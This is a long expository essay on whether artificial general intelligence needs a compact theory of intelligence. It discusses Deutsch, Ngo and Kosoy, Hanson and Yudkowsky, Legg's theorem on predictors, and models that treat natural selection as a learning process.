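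Thermodynamics later gave engineers a limit to aim at. An engine can turn at most 1 − *T*c/*T*h of its heat into work, where *T*h and *T*c are the temperatures of its hot and cold parts in kelvin. With steam at 373 kelvin and a condenser at 300, that is about 20%. Newcomen's engines managed less than 1%, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Carnot worked out the principle behind this limit while still mistakenly thinking of heat as a fluid.

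People often cite the Wright brothers for the other side, because they used a wind tunnel before their first powered flight. Their 1901 glider had produced far less lift than they expected. Engineers of the time calculated lift as *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*, where *S* is the wing's area, *V* is its speed through the air, *C* depends on its shape and angle, and *k* is a constant. The accepted value of *k* was 0.005, but the brothers arrived at about 0.0033, so the old value overstated lift by about half. They then tested some 200 small wings in the tunnel to measure how *C* varied.

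The Wrights could tell from their measurements which wing to build, but not why a wing produces lift. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski were working out the mathematics of lift in the same decade, and the brothers flew in 1903 without it. The Wrights had reliable measurements and a good understanding of how to control an aircraft, and Newcomen had a rough idea of how his engine worked, but none of them had anything as broad as a general theory of intelligence would be.

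In the Oxford Martin School version of his essay, Deutsch writes that trying to make an AGI by training on rewards and punishments is as futile as trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours. But Edward Jenner was vaccinating people against smallpox in 1796, decades before the germ theory of disease, so practical success without a deep explanation is not a freak event. It is hard to say how rare it is, because we remember Newcomen and Jenner better than the many people whose tinkering came to nothing.

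Deutsch could answer that engines and wings differ from minds. A mine owner can measure the water an engine lifts, and the Wrights could measure the force on a wing, but in Deutsch's view nobody can write down a similar measure for thinking. Precedents from engineering don't help much unless a varied set of tests can measure thinking well enough.

### Evolution had no explanation of explanation

The obvious reply to Deutsch is that natural selection, without a theory of what an explanation is, produced people who create explanations. A speaker interviewed by Web of Stories suggests repeating natural selection in a computer. The computer would then choose an AI's number of layers and other settings, which people chose by hand for a Go-playing program.

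Deutsch accepts that the evolution of our ancestors is the only known case of thought beginning, so he needs a reason why engineers can't take the same route. He considers evolving an AGI from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual world, and objects that if the experiment succeeded, it would be the most immoral in history, because nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering. That is a reason not to try, but it doesn't show that the attempt would fail.

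Deutsch's account of how creativity evolved supports a better, more practical objection, which is that a repeat of evolution might stop at a static culture. He argues that the benefits of innovation can hardly have driven the evolution of the human brain, because for hundreds of thousands of years almost nobody in a typical generation benefited from any progress. People benefited instead from acquiring the existing culture faithfully. In Sana Labs' *David Deutsch* he agrees that someone who understands the point of a behaviour needs only a few examples of it. On his account, creativity evolved for acquiring culture, and people put it to other uses much later. He says nobody knows how to prevent a repeat from stopping before that later stage. He could add that nobody knows which features of the genetic code or of our ancestors' lives were essential, so engineers wouldn't know what to copy.

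This is a reasonable case that evolution's route may be unrepeatable in practice, but it also creates a problem for Deutsch. If he is right about prehistory, selection for acquiring a culture produced a much more general ability to create explanations. That makes it harder to insist that training towards a limited objective could never do so. He might reply that natural selection acted on whole creatures living among other thinkers, with no examiner scoring their answers. The disagreement would then be about how rich the training has to be, which experiments can investigate.

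### What would count against the view

Deutsch would not count better conversation or higher test scores as progress toward AGI. In 2011 he judged chatbots no better at seeming to think than Eliza, a program from the 1960s. Chatbots have since become far better, but he had already written that improved imitation would not be a path to AGI. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he and Siskin also write that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. He told The Spectator that existing large language models are not the way to achieve AGI.

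A counterexample would be a system whose makers had no theory of how people create explanations, but which repeatedly produced good new explanations of its own. Thomas suggests that a fair trial would have to control for the user's contribution. A person talking to a language model often supplies the promising questions, criticises the answers and keeps only the successes, so some of the apparent intelligence may be the person's. The trial should use problems whose solutions were not in the training data, allow no human steering, and count every failed attempt. The system's explanations should also predict the results of experiments nobody had yet done. Success in several unrelated fields would be strong evidence that a theory need not come first.

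Deutsch might still refuse to accept an AGI built without a theory. He holds that we always need an explanation of how a program works to judge whether it really thinks, because without one we can't rule out that its ideas came from its programmers. That is a reasonable concern, and records of the system's training and use can often show where an idea came from. But if only a full explanation of how the system works is enough, no AGI built without a theory could ever count as one, and no observation could refute the claim that a theory must come first.

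## Whether intelligence has a compact theory at all

Deutsch expects the missing theory of intelligence to be short, perhaps a single idea. If no such theory exists, engineers can build intelligence only by going ahead without one. People who agree that natural selection produced intelligence without a theory still disagree about whether one exists.

### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo described the disagreement by comparing momentum with fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity for a planet and a billiard ball alike, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as useful to biologists, but they cannot write a simple equation for an animal's fitness in terms of its basic traits. A coat that keeps a fox alive in the Arctic would be a burden in the Sahara, so an account of the fox's fitness has to cover the whole animal and its environment. Ngo was sceptical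 of the belief that intelligence is more like momentum, which he called "realism about rationality".

His main reason was that the intelligent systems we know of, including human brains, animal brains and neural networks, are messy. He granted that people solve many problems that evolution never prepared them for, which seems to suggest some general principle. But an animal can thrive in a habitat its ancestors never saw, and that doesn't make fitness any easier to write down.

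Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, replied that nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among all possible continents. There can still be a fairly simple physics of planets that explains what shapes continents are likely to have. She thinks a human brain is like Africa because many of its details reflect accidents of evolution and the limits of nerve cells, whereas a theory of intelligence would describe the whole range of possible minds.

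Kosoy also argued that we should expect the rules of good reasoning to be simple, because people use them to discover the laws of physics, which makes rationality more fundamental than physics. This argument is less convincing. Ngo answered that people can use mathematics to analyse tic-tac-toe even though mathematics is far more complicated than the game, so a tool for finding simple laws need not itself be simple.

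Fitness is also an awkward example for Ngo's side. The formula for how a small advantage spreads through a population is compact and applies to finches, foxes and bacteria. Biologists usually can't derive the size of the advantage from a description of the gene, so they measure it. A compact theory can therefore have inputs that nobody knows how to calculate. One participant in the discussion concluded that even if intelligence is like fitness, there may be a theory of it to discover, something like the theory of evolution.

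Ngo answered that the abstract theory of evolution doesn't help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy pointed out that birds already exist, and that someone who had to make one from scratch might well need a theory of self-replicating machines. She also cited cryptography, which had almost no theory in the 1930s although people had used ciphers since ancient times. Its practitioners could have called it hopelessly messy then. Designers can now trace the security of many different systems to a few mathematical conjectures.

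Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested asking how much people could build on top of a theory. The designer of a search engine can ignore logic gates, because gates behave so predictably that many layers of design can rest on them. Theories of how to run a company are also useful, but too imprecise to support many layers. Shah guessed that a theory of rationality would be imprecise in the same way. If he is right, a compact theory of intelligence might be true and still give engineers only rough guidance.

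Another objection was that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they improve. The standard method for multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with *n* rows, takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-row tables with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and larger tables can be split into quarters repeatedly so that the same method applies at each step. For tables with 1,024 rows, this cuts the count from about 1.07 billion to about 282 million. Later methods need even fewer multiplications for enormous tables but are much more complicated. Intelligence might be similar, with a simple method that works badly and a series of better ones that are hard to understand.

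Kosoy thought a theory could at least establish how the quality of an algorithm depends on its length and running time. She conceded that if better algorithms for intelligence keep getting longer, human-level AI would probably take much more time, because evolution's search used enormous resources that engineers can't easily match.

Ngo has since moved towards his critics. In 2022 he told Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that general intelligence was still a "pre-paradigmatic concept", meaning that people know roughly what it covers but not how it works. He hoped for a more precise theory, and noted that the industrial revolution began before anyone had a precise concept of energy. He later wrote that his position had changed dramatically and was now very close to the realism he had once doubted. He has been looking for a "scale-free" theory of agents, whose principles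 would apply to parts of a mind as well as to whole societies. He hasn't found it yet, so his new position rests on what he expects research to find.

### Architecture or content

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had a related argument on their shared blog in 2008 and in a live debate in 2011. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson says the main issue is how many powerful insights into the architecture of thinking remain undiscovered. He uses "architecture" to mean a thinker's general design, as opposed to its content, which is the particular facts and skills it has picked up. If a few such insights would make a huge difference, a single team that found one could build an AI that soon knew more than the rest of the world. Hanson thinks this very unlikely, because he expects great ability to come mostly from content and computing power.

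Yudkowsky offered several pieces of evidence for undiscovered architecture, and Hanson explained each of them another way.

| Evidence Yudkowsky offered | Hanson's explanation |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others | Clever people may marry each other, skill at one task may help with another, or brains may differ in some chemical resource |
| People make characteristic errors in reasoning | Any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and cost |
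| The invention of science brought progress in many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with one another, but no change in their brains |

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about brain evolution. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans came to dominate chimpanzees completely, which suggests that a change in brain design had an enormous effect. Hanson thinks the human advantage was culture, which brings little benefit until a species has enough of it. He adds that whatever first set humans apart didn't immediately let them support a larger population, but only made their population grow faster. He infers that any improvement in brain design mattered mainly because it helped innovations spread. Who is right about the gap between humans and chimpanzees depends partly on the evidence from tools. But Hanson's account is compatible with a compact theory, because the ability to pick up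 a culture might rest on a simple mechanism.

At the 2011 debate, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson thought this probably meant little, since contrarians usually win such debates. In 2017 Yudkowsky claimed support from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Centuries of human Go knowledge had turned out to be unnecessary, but Hanson did not think one game was strong evidence about general ability. In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn reviewed both men's predictions and judged that Hanson had probably done a little better.

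Language models partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson had cited Doug Lenat, who concluded from his early AI work that the main obstacle was a lack of content. To supply that content, the staff of Lenat's Cyc project entered facts and rules by hand for decades, but they did not produce general intelligence. Language models instead use a general-purpose architecture that can learn from almost any text, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But a network with this architecture has no knowledge until it is trained, and the text that makes it useful is content that people accumulated over centuries, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content.

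A simple learner could produce a mind full of miscellaneous content, so whether the learner has a compact description is a separate question from whether the finished mind does. The finished mind almost certainly doesn't, if only because it contains so many unrelated facts, which leaves the dispute over whether the learner does.

### A perfect predictor that nobody can run

Mathematicians have had a candidate theory of an ideal learner since 1964, when Ray Solomonoff published his method of induction. Imagine a string of 0s and 1s that arrives one digit at a time, and a predictor that must guess the next digit. Solomonoff induction treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the string comes from. It works in three steps:

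1. Give each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program of *n* bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.
2. Throw out every program whose output disagrees with the digits seen so far.
3. Predict the next digit by a weighted vote of the programs that remain.

Suppose the first 100 digits alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0. A 10-bit program that alternates forever would produce them, and so would a 20-bit program that prints 01 fifty times and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, so if these were the only candidates, the predicted chance that the next digit is 0 would be 1,024 in 1,025. If the next digit were 1, the shorter program would be ruled out and the prediction would immediately switch to all 1s.

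Solomonoff proved that his prediction method learns any pattern a computer can generate, and that its total error stays below a limit proportional to the length of the shortest program for the pattern. Marcus Hutter extended the method to a system called AIXI, which also chooses actions to get as much reward as possible. AIXI's definition fits in a few lines and covers every computable environment, so it looks like a compact theory of intelligence.

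No computer can carry out either method exactly, because some programs run forever without printing another digit, and Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of them. Ngo left AIXI out of his argument as a brute-force approach, for the same reason that he wouldn't call physics a simple yet powerful description of biology. This seems fair, since a general theory of intelligence would have to explain how a finite system comes close to very good prediction, and Solomonoff induction only defines such prediction.

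### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, showed in 2006 that there is, in full generality, no equally elegant theory of a predictor that a computer could run. His paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* defines the complexity of a sequence as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and defines the complexity of a predictor in the same way. A predictor has learned a sequence if, from some point on, it gets every digit right. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data.

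The proof starts by turning any predictor into a program that runs it and always prints the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor is then wrong about every digit of the program's output. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each answer. So every predictor fails completely on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor.

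Now consider a predictor *p* that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, and write *K*(*p*) for its own complexity. The sequence that defeats *p* must have a complexity above *n*, so *p* can't be much simpler than *n* either. Legg also describes a predictor that comes close to this minimum. His two bounds are:

- Every such predictor has *K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*.
- At least one such predictor has *K*(*p*) < *n* + 1 + 2 log₂(*n* + 1) + *c*′.

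Here *c* and *c*′ are constants that do not depend on *n*. For *n* = 1,000,000, the extra terms in the upper bound add about 41 bits, so apart from the constants, the simplest successful predictor has a complexity of almost exactly a million bits. The predictor used to prove the upper bound must contain the exact number of programs up to *n* bits long that print forever. That number exists, but no general method can calculate it.

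Legg then proved that although some predictors learn every sequence up to complexity *n*, beyond some value of *n* no one can prove that any particular predictor does. Suppose such proofs existed for every *n*. A short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one about the chosen *n*, and print the predictor it concerned. The program would need only some fixed instructions and about log₂ *n* bits to specify *n*. The predictor it printed would have a complexity of at least about *n*, but for large *n* a program that short can't print anything so complex. Legg put the limit at around *n* = 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and computer.

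He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This gives some support to the case for search, because a predictor could work even if nobody can prove how general it is. But the theorem is about proving success on every sequence up to a given complexity. Engineers might still prove something more modest, or explain why a predictor does well on the problems they care about.

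### What the theorem leaves open

Complexity in Legg's sense is different from everyday difficulty. A million bits is 125 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. Simple predictors can also learn some very complex sequences. A predictor that always answers 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that becomes all 0s after some point, however complex its beginning.

The sequences that require complex predictors take an enormous amount of computation to produce. Legg shows that one fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence that some program can generate quickly enough to reach the *n*th digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, once *n* is large enough. For the hundredth digit, that limit is more than 10³⁰ steps. Ordinary sources of data, such as the weather or a conversation, are not known to need computation that grows nearly this fast, so Legg's lower bound gives no reason to think that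 a general predictor for them must be complex.

That short predictor isn't practical. After seeing *n* digits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. For 100 digits, that is about 2²⁰², or 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. The problem is trivial with unlimited computation but becomes interesting again when computation is realistically limited. Legg notes that his lower bound has a counterpart for measures of complexity that include running time, so a predictor with limited computation still fails on some sequence that takes only slightly more computation to generate. But the proof constructs that sequence specifically to defeat the predictor, and weather isn't generated that way.

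People can't predict everything up to a modest level of complexity either. A program for a modern cipher, including its secret key, can fit in a few thousand bits, yet nobody who sees only the output can guess the next digit better than chance. Human intelligence handles a much narrower range of problems than Legg's predictors must, so a compact theory of it would have to draw on the regularities of the world people live in and the limits of their brains. Legg thought that restricting both the environment and the predictor might be the only reasonable way forward, though it would make the mathematics much harder.

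### How long the human recipe can be

The genome sets a rough limit on how much information a human learner inherits. It contains about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record. That makes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. Most cells carry two copies of the genome, but the copies are so similar that the second adds little.

The part of the genome that matters for intelligence must be smaller than the whole. Long stretches are repetitive, and many genes do work unrelated to thinking, such as running the liver. On the other hand, DNA does nothing without an egg cell to read it, and the size of the genome doesn't include that cell's machinery. But animals that are not especially clever share much of this machinery, so it probably contains little that is specific to human intelligence.

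This limit applies only to the recipe. The finished mind also contains what a person has learned. The genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain, but experience can supply much more information. In 2006, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. At that rate, one eye takes a little over ten minutes to send as many bits as the whole genome holds. Most of those bits are redundant, but childhood lasts for years and includes everything that other people teach.

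The genome counts against any theory on which people inherit their knowledge in full detail. It is weaker evidence for a compact theory than it may seem, because 775 megabytes can hold the text of several hundred long books. That is enough room for one general learning rule, but also for thousands of specialised programs of the kind Tooby describes. Someone who believes in a single principle must also argue that most of the genome is irrelevant to intelligence or repeats the same idea.

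### Intelligence without an essence

Scott Alexander argues in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) that intelligence can be an ordinary, fuzzy concept, like strength. He is replying to critics who sometimes accuse people who forecast very intelligent machines of treating intelligence as a mysterious essence. When people say that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, they mean that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and so on. They use one word because these abilities usually go together. The word is useful even though there may be no fact about whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, if one is the better boxer and the other lifts more.

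Alexander thinks mental abilities are correlated about as closely as physical ones. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect, and the grip strengths of a person's two hands have a correlation of 0.76. He also notes that the chess champion Garry Kasparov once scored 135 on an IQ test. That is low for the world's best player if all abilities match, but far higher than one would expect if chess skill were unrelated to other abilities.

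A correlation like this does not show that one mechanism lies behind all the abilities, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. If people had 100 small abilities that varied independently and mattered equally, and each test drew on a random 72 of them, two tests would share about 52, and their scores would have a correlation of about 52/72, or 0.72. That matches the figure for the SAT, even though none of these abilities is general. So Alexander is right that the word "intelligence" can be useful without an essence behind it, though a common mechanism remains possible.

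His view also doesn't rule out a compact theory. He suggests that the abilities of animals and AI systems rise together because each has a network that can learn almost anything, and that such a network does better with greater size, a cleverer arrangement of its parts, and more training data. This is a compact claim about what makes intelligence increase. It doesn't explain how a network uses these things to produce an answer, so it is closer to the dog breeders' rule that like produces like than to genetics. Theories of the training process try to go further by giving equations for what a network learns.

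For some purposes a rule of that kind is enough. Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can become stronger, and we can understand this without a theory of strength. In the same way, AI that is good enough at designing chips could help build better AI, whether or not anyone finds a theory of intelligence.

### The case for one underlying principle

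In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that general intelligence depends on a definite core mechanism, which a system either has or lacks. A system that has it may still perform badly for a while, for example because the mechanism gets little computing power or because habits often override it.

Ruthenis begins with two examples from mathematics. The first is Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A system that falls just short can't do this, so a small difference in design makes a difference in kind. The second is probability theory, where a few reasonable requirements on how to weigh evidence lead to a single set of rules. Anyone who departs from those rules can end up with inconsistent beliefs. Ruthenis infers that some abilities are all-or-nothing, and that mathematics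 may allow only one way to have them.

Ruthenis then argues that human thought is universal in a similar sense. People can think about any mathematical object, with pen and paper if necessary, and they can treat a complicated system as one simpler thing, as when they describe thousands of traders as a market. He thinks any agent needs this ability because an agent is smaller than the world it lives in and has to work with simplified models. Markets, molecules and stories follow very different rules, and the agent can't know in advance which rules it will meet, so it must be able to model anything. Ruthenis concludes that every general intelligence must be general in the way humans are.

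What a system can do is a doubtful guide to how it does it. A laptop and a grid of black and white cells that update by one fixed rule can both be Turing-complete, but they have almost nothing in common inside. Two minds could likewise understand the same things in very different ways. Probability theory doesn't settle the design of a mind either. To describe every possible dependence among 100 yes-or-no facts, a reasoner would need 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 numbers, about 10³⁰. A real mind has to take shortcuts, and the rules of probability alone don't determine which ones.

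One reader raised the different objection that Turing-completeness is extremely easy to achieve, and some systems reach it with a single type of instruction. If general intelligence is similar, simple neural networks may have passed the threshold by the 1990s, and everything since then has been a matter of degree. The reader added that people had repeatedly thought abilities such as planning or understanding language required a general core, until engineers achieved them without one.

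The same reader asked what the world would look like if there were no threshold. Ruthenis answered that we would often fail to understand other animals. For instance, an octopus might get food through a series of actions, and no human could work out why they succeeded. In fact, people can usually explain what an animal is doing and why it works, which is some evidence that human understanding is very broad. But animals live in the same physical world as we do and mostly want food, safety and mates, so a mind with many specialised abilities might understand them nearly as well.

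Ruthenis admits that testing a system from the outside may not reveal whether it has the core mechanism. He tells a language model that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1, then asks for 3 plus vulpnftj. The model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen the word used as a variable. In 2023 he thought models did this by filling slots in patterns they had already learned, from simple arithmetic to whole styles of reasoning, and that they could not create new patterns. But he accepts that if the patterns were numerous and abstract enough, slot-filling would in the limit amount to general intelligence. A system could then be fully general without the single mechanism he describes, though he expects that route to be extremely inefficient.

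## The case that evolution was itself a general learning process

Ruthenis looks for a general mechanism inside the finished mind, but it might instead lie in the process that made the mind. On this view, natural selection is a way of learning. Variants arise, selection keeps those that do well, and genomes come to store knowledge about the world. The same process produced eyes, wings and immune systems as well as brains. Human intelligence would then have come from a general process, and evolution would not be an example of producing intelligence without one.

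Richard Watson, who studies evolution with computer models, comes close to this argument in *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* He writes that evolution may have started off blind, but "with a couple of billion years of experience it has got smarter". Even when small improvements are enough to produce an eye, he thinks earlier selection may have found the building blocks that made the problem easy, so we should not conclude that the process was dumb. Watson is writing about biology, not AI, but someone could give the same answer to a forecaster who says that blind search produced the human mind.

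The strength of this answer depends on what "learning" and "general" mean.

### Selection and Bayes' rule

The simplest reason to call selection a kind of learning is that it follows the same formula as Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs in response to evidence.

Suppose a population has *N* members, a share *x* of them carry some variant, and each carrier leaves *f* offspring on average, all of which inherit the variant. The next generation contains *N* × *x* × *f* carriers. Its total size is *N* times the mean fitness, which is the average number of offspring across the whole population. Dividing the number of carriers by the total gives:

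new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness

Now suppose someone is weighing several hypotheses. Her belief in one of them before she sees the evidence is its prior, and the chance of that evidence if the hypothesis is true is its likelihood. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the hypothesis is true and the evidence turns up. She then divides by the overall chance of the evidence, which is the average likelihood of all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. The result is her new belief, called the posterior:

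posterior = prior × likelihood / probability of the evidence

Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, treat each type of organism as a hypothesis and its fitness as a likelihood, which makes the two formulas identical. Fitness, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1, but this doesn't matter because only the ratios between the types' fitnesses affect the result.

For example, suppose 10% of a population carry a variant that gives them 10% more offspring than the rest. If the others have a fitness of 1, the mean fitness is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.01, and the variant's share after one generation is 0.11/1.01, or about 10.9%. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation, so the variant's share is 49.9% after 23 generations and passes half in the 24th, at 52.3%.

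The same numbers could apply to a belief about a coin. Someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a coin is biased to land heads 55% of the time, and a 90% chance that it is fair. Each head multiplies the odds of bias by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1, so it takes 24 heads in a row for bias to become more likely than fairness. Each tail would multiply the odds by 0.9, like a year in which the variant was a handicap.

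### Where the match ends

After 24 heads in a row, most people would suspect that the coin had two heads. Bayes' rule can't lead to that conclusion here, because the two-headed coin was not among the hypotheses and so had a prior of zero. In the same way, selection can't spread a variant until a mutation has produced it. Bayes' rule matches how selection sorts existing variants, but nothing in it corresponds to the mutations that create new ones. Rappeport and Nitzan leave mutation out of their model and do not try to explain how new complex organisms arise.

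How general selection is depends partly on which variants it has to work with. Like selection, Solomonoff's ideal predictor follows Bayes' rule, but it is general because it starts with every possible program. A population starts with the variants it happens to contain, and mutation adds only variants close to those.

Chance also makes selection differ from careful reasoning, which doesn't lose a good hypothesis by accident. The formula for selection gives the average result, which is reliable only when a variant has many carriers. Suppose a variant with the same 10% advantage starts as a single mutant, and the number of offspring varies randomly in the way biologists usually assume. The variant will die out more than four times in five because its first few carriers are unlucky. Biologists call such chance changes drift.

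The formula also assumes that the advantage stays the same for all 24 generations. A drought might reverse it, which is like swapping the coin halfway through. A reasoner who had become confident about the old coin could still change her mind, but a population that had lost its other variants would have to wait for new mutations. Fitness can also depend on how common a variant is, for instance when predators learn to look for the most common colour of prey, whereas a hypothesis doesn't become less likely just because more people believe it.

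### A formula that also fits pebbles

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the comparison to gradient descent and most other learning algorithms. He starts from the Price equation, which biologists use to divide a change in the average value of a trait into two parts:

change in average = Cov(*w*, *θ*) + E(*w* × Δ*θ*)

Here *θ* is the value of the trait, *w* is fitness divided by mean fitness, and Δ*θ* is any difference in the trait between parents and their offspring. Cov is covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and E is an average. The Cov term is the change in the average trait value due to some values becoming more common, and the E term is the change due to the values themselves altering.

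The covariance equals the slope of fitness against the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait. If beak length has a variance of 4 square millimetres and each extra millimetre raises relative fitness by 0.05, selection lengthens the average beak by 0.2 millimetres in a generation. This is like a step of gradient descent, except that the variance sets the step size.

Frank calls his result a universal law, but he adds that it is a way of dividing change into parts rather than an empirical hypothesis. The Price equation assumes nothing about what is changing, so it also describes things that nobody would call learners.

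Suppose half the pebbles on a beach are 2 centimetres wide and half are 4. A storm carries off half of the small ones and leaves all the large ones. Average survival is 0.75, so the new share of large pebbles is 0.5 × 1/0.75, or two-thirds, as Bayes' rule gives. The average width rises from 3 centimetres to 3.33. The Price equation gives the same rise of 0.33 by multiplying the slope of relative survival against width, one-third per centimetre, by the variance in width, which is 1.

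The beach has not learned anything in an interesting sense. Pebbles don't breed, so improvements can't build up, and a beach with larger pebbles can't do anything new. Natural selection does match Bayes' rule, but that isn't enough to show that it is a general learner. It would also have to generalise, by producing organisms that do well in conditions different from those they evolved in.

### How development can store the past

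In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue that evolution can learn from past experience. Learning theory explains how a system can acquire knowledge from the past through small adjustments and use it to guide later behaviour towards good outcomes. They think the same principles might explain how organisms become better at evolving, how ecosystems become organised, and how separate organisms join to form new individuals.

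The idea depends on how bodies develop. Genes turn one another up and down, and this network of influences shapes the body as it grows. Mutations can change how strongly genes in the network affect one another. Suppose that long forelegs have usually been useful only to animals whose hind legs were also long. A mutation that makes the two lengths vary together will tend to spread, because its carriers will have fewer offspring with mismatched legs. Later, a single random mutation can lengthen all four legs.

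Watson uses limb length to show how this can make later evolution easier. If each limb varied separately, a taller animal would need several mutations, and the animals in between might be less fit, which would put them in a valley on the fitness landscape. Once the limbs vary together, a single mutation crosses that valley. Mutations are as random as before, but past selection has changed which bodies a random mutation is likely to produce.

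Watson, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"*, simulated gene networks that also evolved to store several body patterns at once, each favoured by past selection. The networks could rebuild a whole pattern from part of it, much as some artificial neural networks can complete a damaged picture. *Evolutionary Connectionism* goes further and argues that selection on the connections between genes is equivalent to a form of learning by reward.

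*Evolution by natural induction* (2025) makes a more radical proposal, in which natural selection plays a smaller part. It describes networks whose connections adjust by different amounts, so that the system reorganises itself in the same way as a neural network that learns associations. This can produce memory and generalisation without natural selection. In some cases, selection might only preserve adaptations that this process had already produced. The proposal is theoretical, but if it is right, the general learner would be this process rather than natural selection.

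### An experiment with eight insects

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested whether a simulated gene network could generalise. The network turned a set of starting gene levels into an adult body, drawn as an insect with four parts, such as antennae and front wings. Each part could be present or absent. The researchers defined a family of eight bodies with different combinations of these parts, but selected for only three of them.

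The environment favoured one of the three bodies for a fixed number of generations, then switched to another. A single genotype represented the population average. Mutations changed the starting gene levels and, by much smaller amounts, the connections between genes. The model kept a mutation only if it raised fitness in the current environment.

Afterwards, the researchers froze the connections, fed in 5,000 random sets of starting levels, and counted which bodies developed. A network that had memorised its examples would produce only the three selected bodies, while one that had learned what the examples had in common would produce all eight.

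The results depended heavily on how often the environment switched during 24 million generations.

| Generations between switches | Bodies the network tended to produce |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise body that no environment had favoured |
| 40,000 | The three selected bodies and, less often, three others from the family |
| 2 million | The first two bodies that selection had favoured |
| 4 million | Only the first body that selection had favoured |

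No rate of switching led the network to produce the whole family. At moderate rates the problem was overfitting, which happens when a learner fits the accidents of its examples as well as the pattern behind them. With a switch every 20,000 generations, the network first got better at producing both the three selected bodies and the family as a whole. It then kept improving on the three but got worse at the rest.

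Engineers have several ways to reduce overfitting in neural networks, and Kouvaris and colleagues tried biological versions of them:

- Small random changes to the favoured body in each generation delayed the overfitting but did not prevent it.
- A fitness cost that fell mainly on strong connections kept the network from getting worse at the unseen bodies.
- A fitness cost proportional to the strength of each connection, which tends to remove weak connections altogether, led the network to produce all eight bodies.

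Removing weak connections worked because the traits that make up a single part, such as the front wings, went together in every example. Separate parts happened to go together in only some of the three examples, so the connections between them were weaker. The penalty on connections removed these accidental links and kept the ones within each part.

Selection didn't need foresight to favor networks with few connections, because the penalty on connections lowered fitness immediately. Real cells face a similar penalty, since they use resources to make the proteins that regulate genes. The penalty also helped later evolution. When the researchers kept the connections fixed and let only the starting levels evolve, networks with few connections adapted faster to the eight environments. The other networks could never produce one particular body out of the eight.

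This is good evidence that selection can generalise, at least in a simulation. However, the researchers chose a family whose parts vary independently, and they note that a cost that removes connections suits problems of that kind. The result also depended on the strength of the cost, since a value of 0.22 produced the whole family but at 0.4 the network learned nothing. Each new body only recombined familiar parts, because the model could not produce new ones.

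### Overfitting in whole populations

Rappeport and Nitzan studied overfitting in populations of many competing types. Each simulated organism responded to a cue, such as temperature, according to a formula. Formulas with more adjustable numbers could produce more complex responses, and the ideal response had its own level of complexity. Complexity did not itself reduce fitness.

In any generation, the fittest organism usually belonged to the most complex group, because among so many intricate responses, some were likely to fit the conditions of the moment, including their random noise. But the winner in one generation tended to do worse in the next, and a different complex type took its place. Over a whole run, the population usually came to consist of organisms about as complex as the ideal response. Rappeport and Nitzan call the drawback of excessive complexity "overfitness".

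Selection favours steady success because fitness multiplies across generations. A type with a fitness of 1.5 in one generation and 0.6 in the next averages 1.05, but its population shrinks by a tenth over the two, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A type with a steady fitness of 1 will overtake it. Rappeport and Nitzan also found that frequent changes in the environment favour simpler organisms.

Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, show that selection can favour generalists even when the overall environment never changes. In their model, each individual faces a randomly chosen version of the environment in each generation. They compare this to the evolution of antibodies, where some cells may bind a feature that many strains of a germ share and others a feature that only some strains have. A type whose success varies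 a lot between versions of the environment is more affected by chance, which puts it at a disadvantage. Engineers create a similar effect when they train a neural network on small batches of examples rather than all at once.

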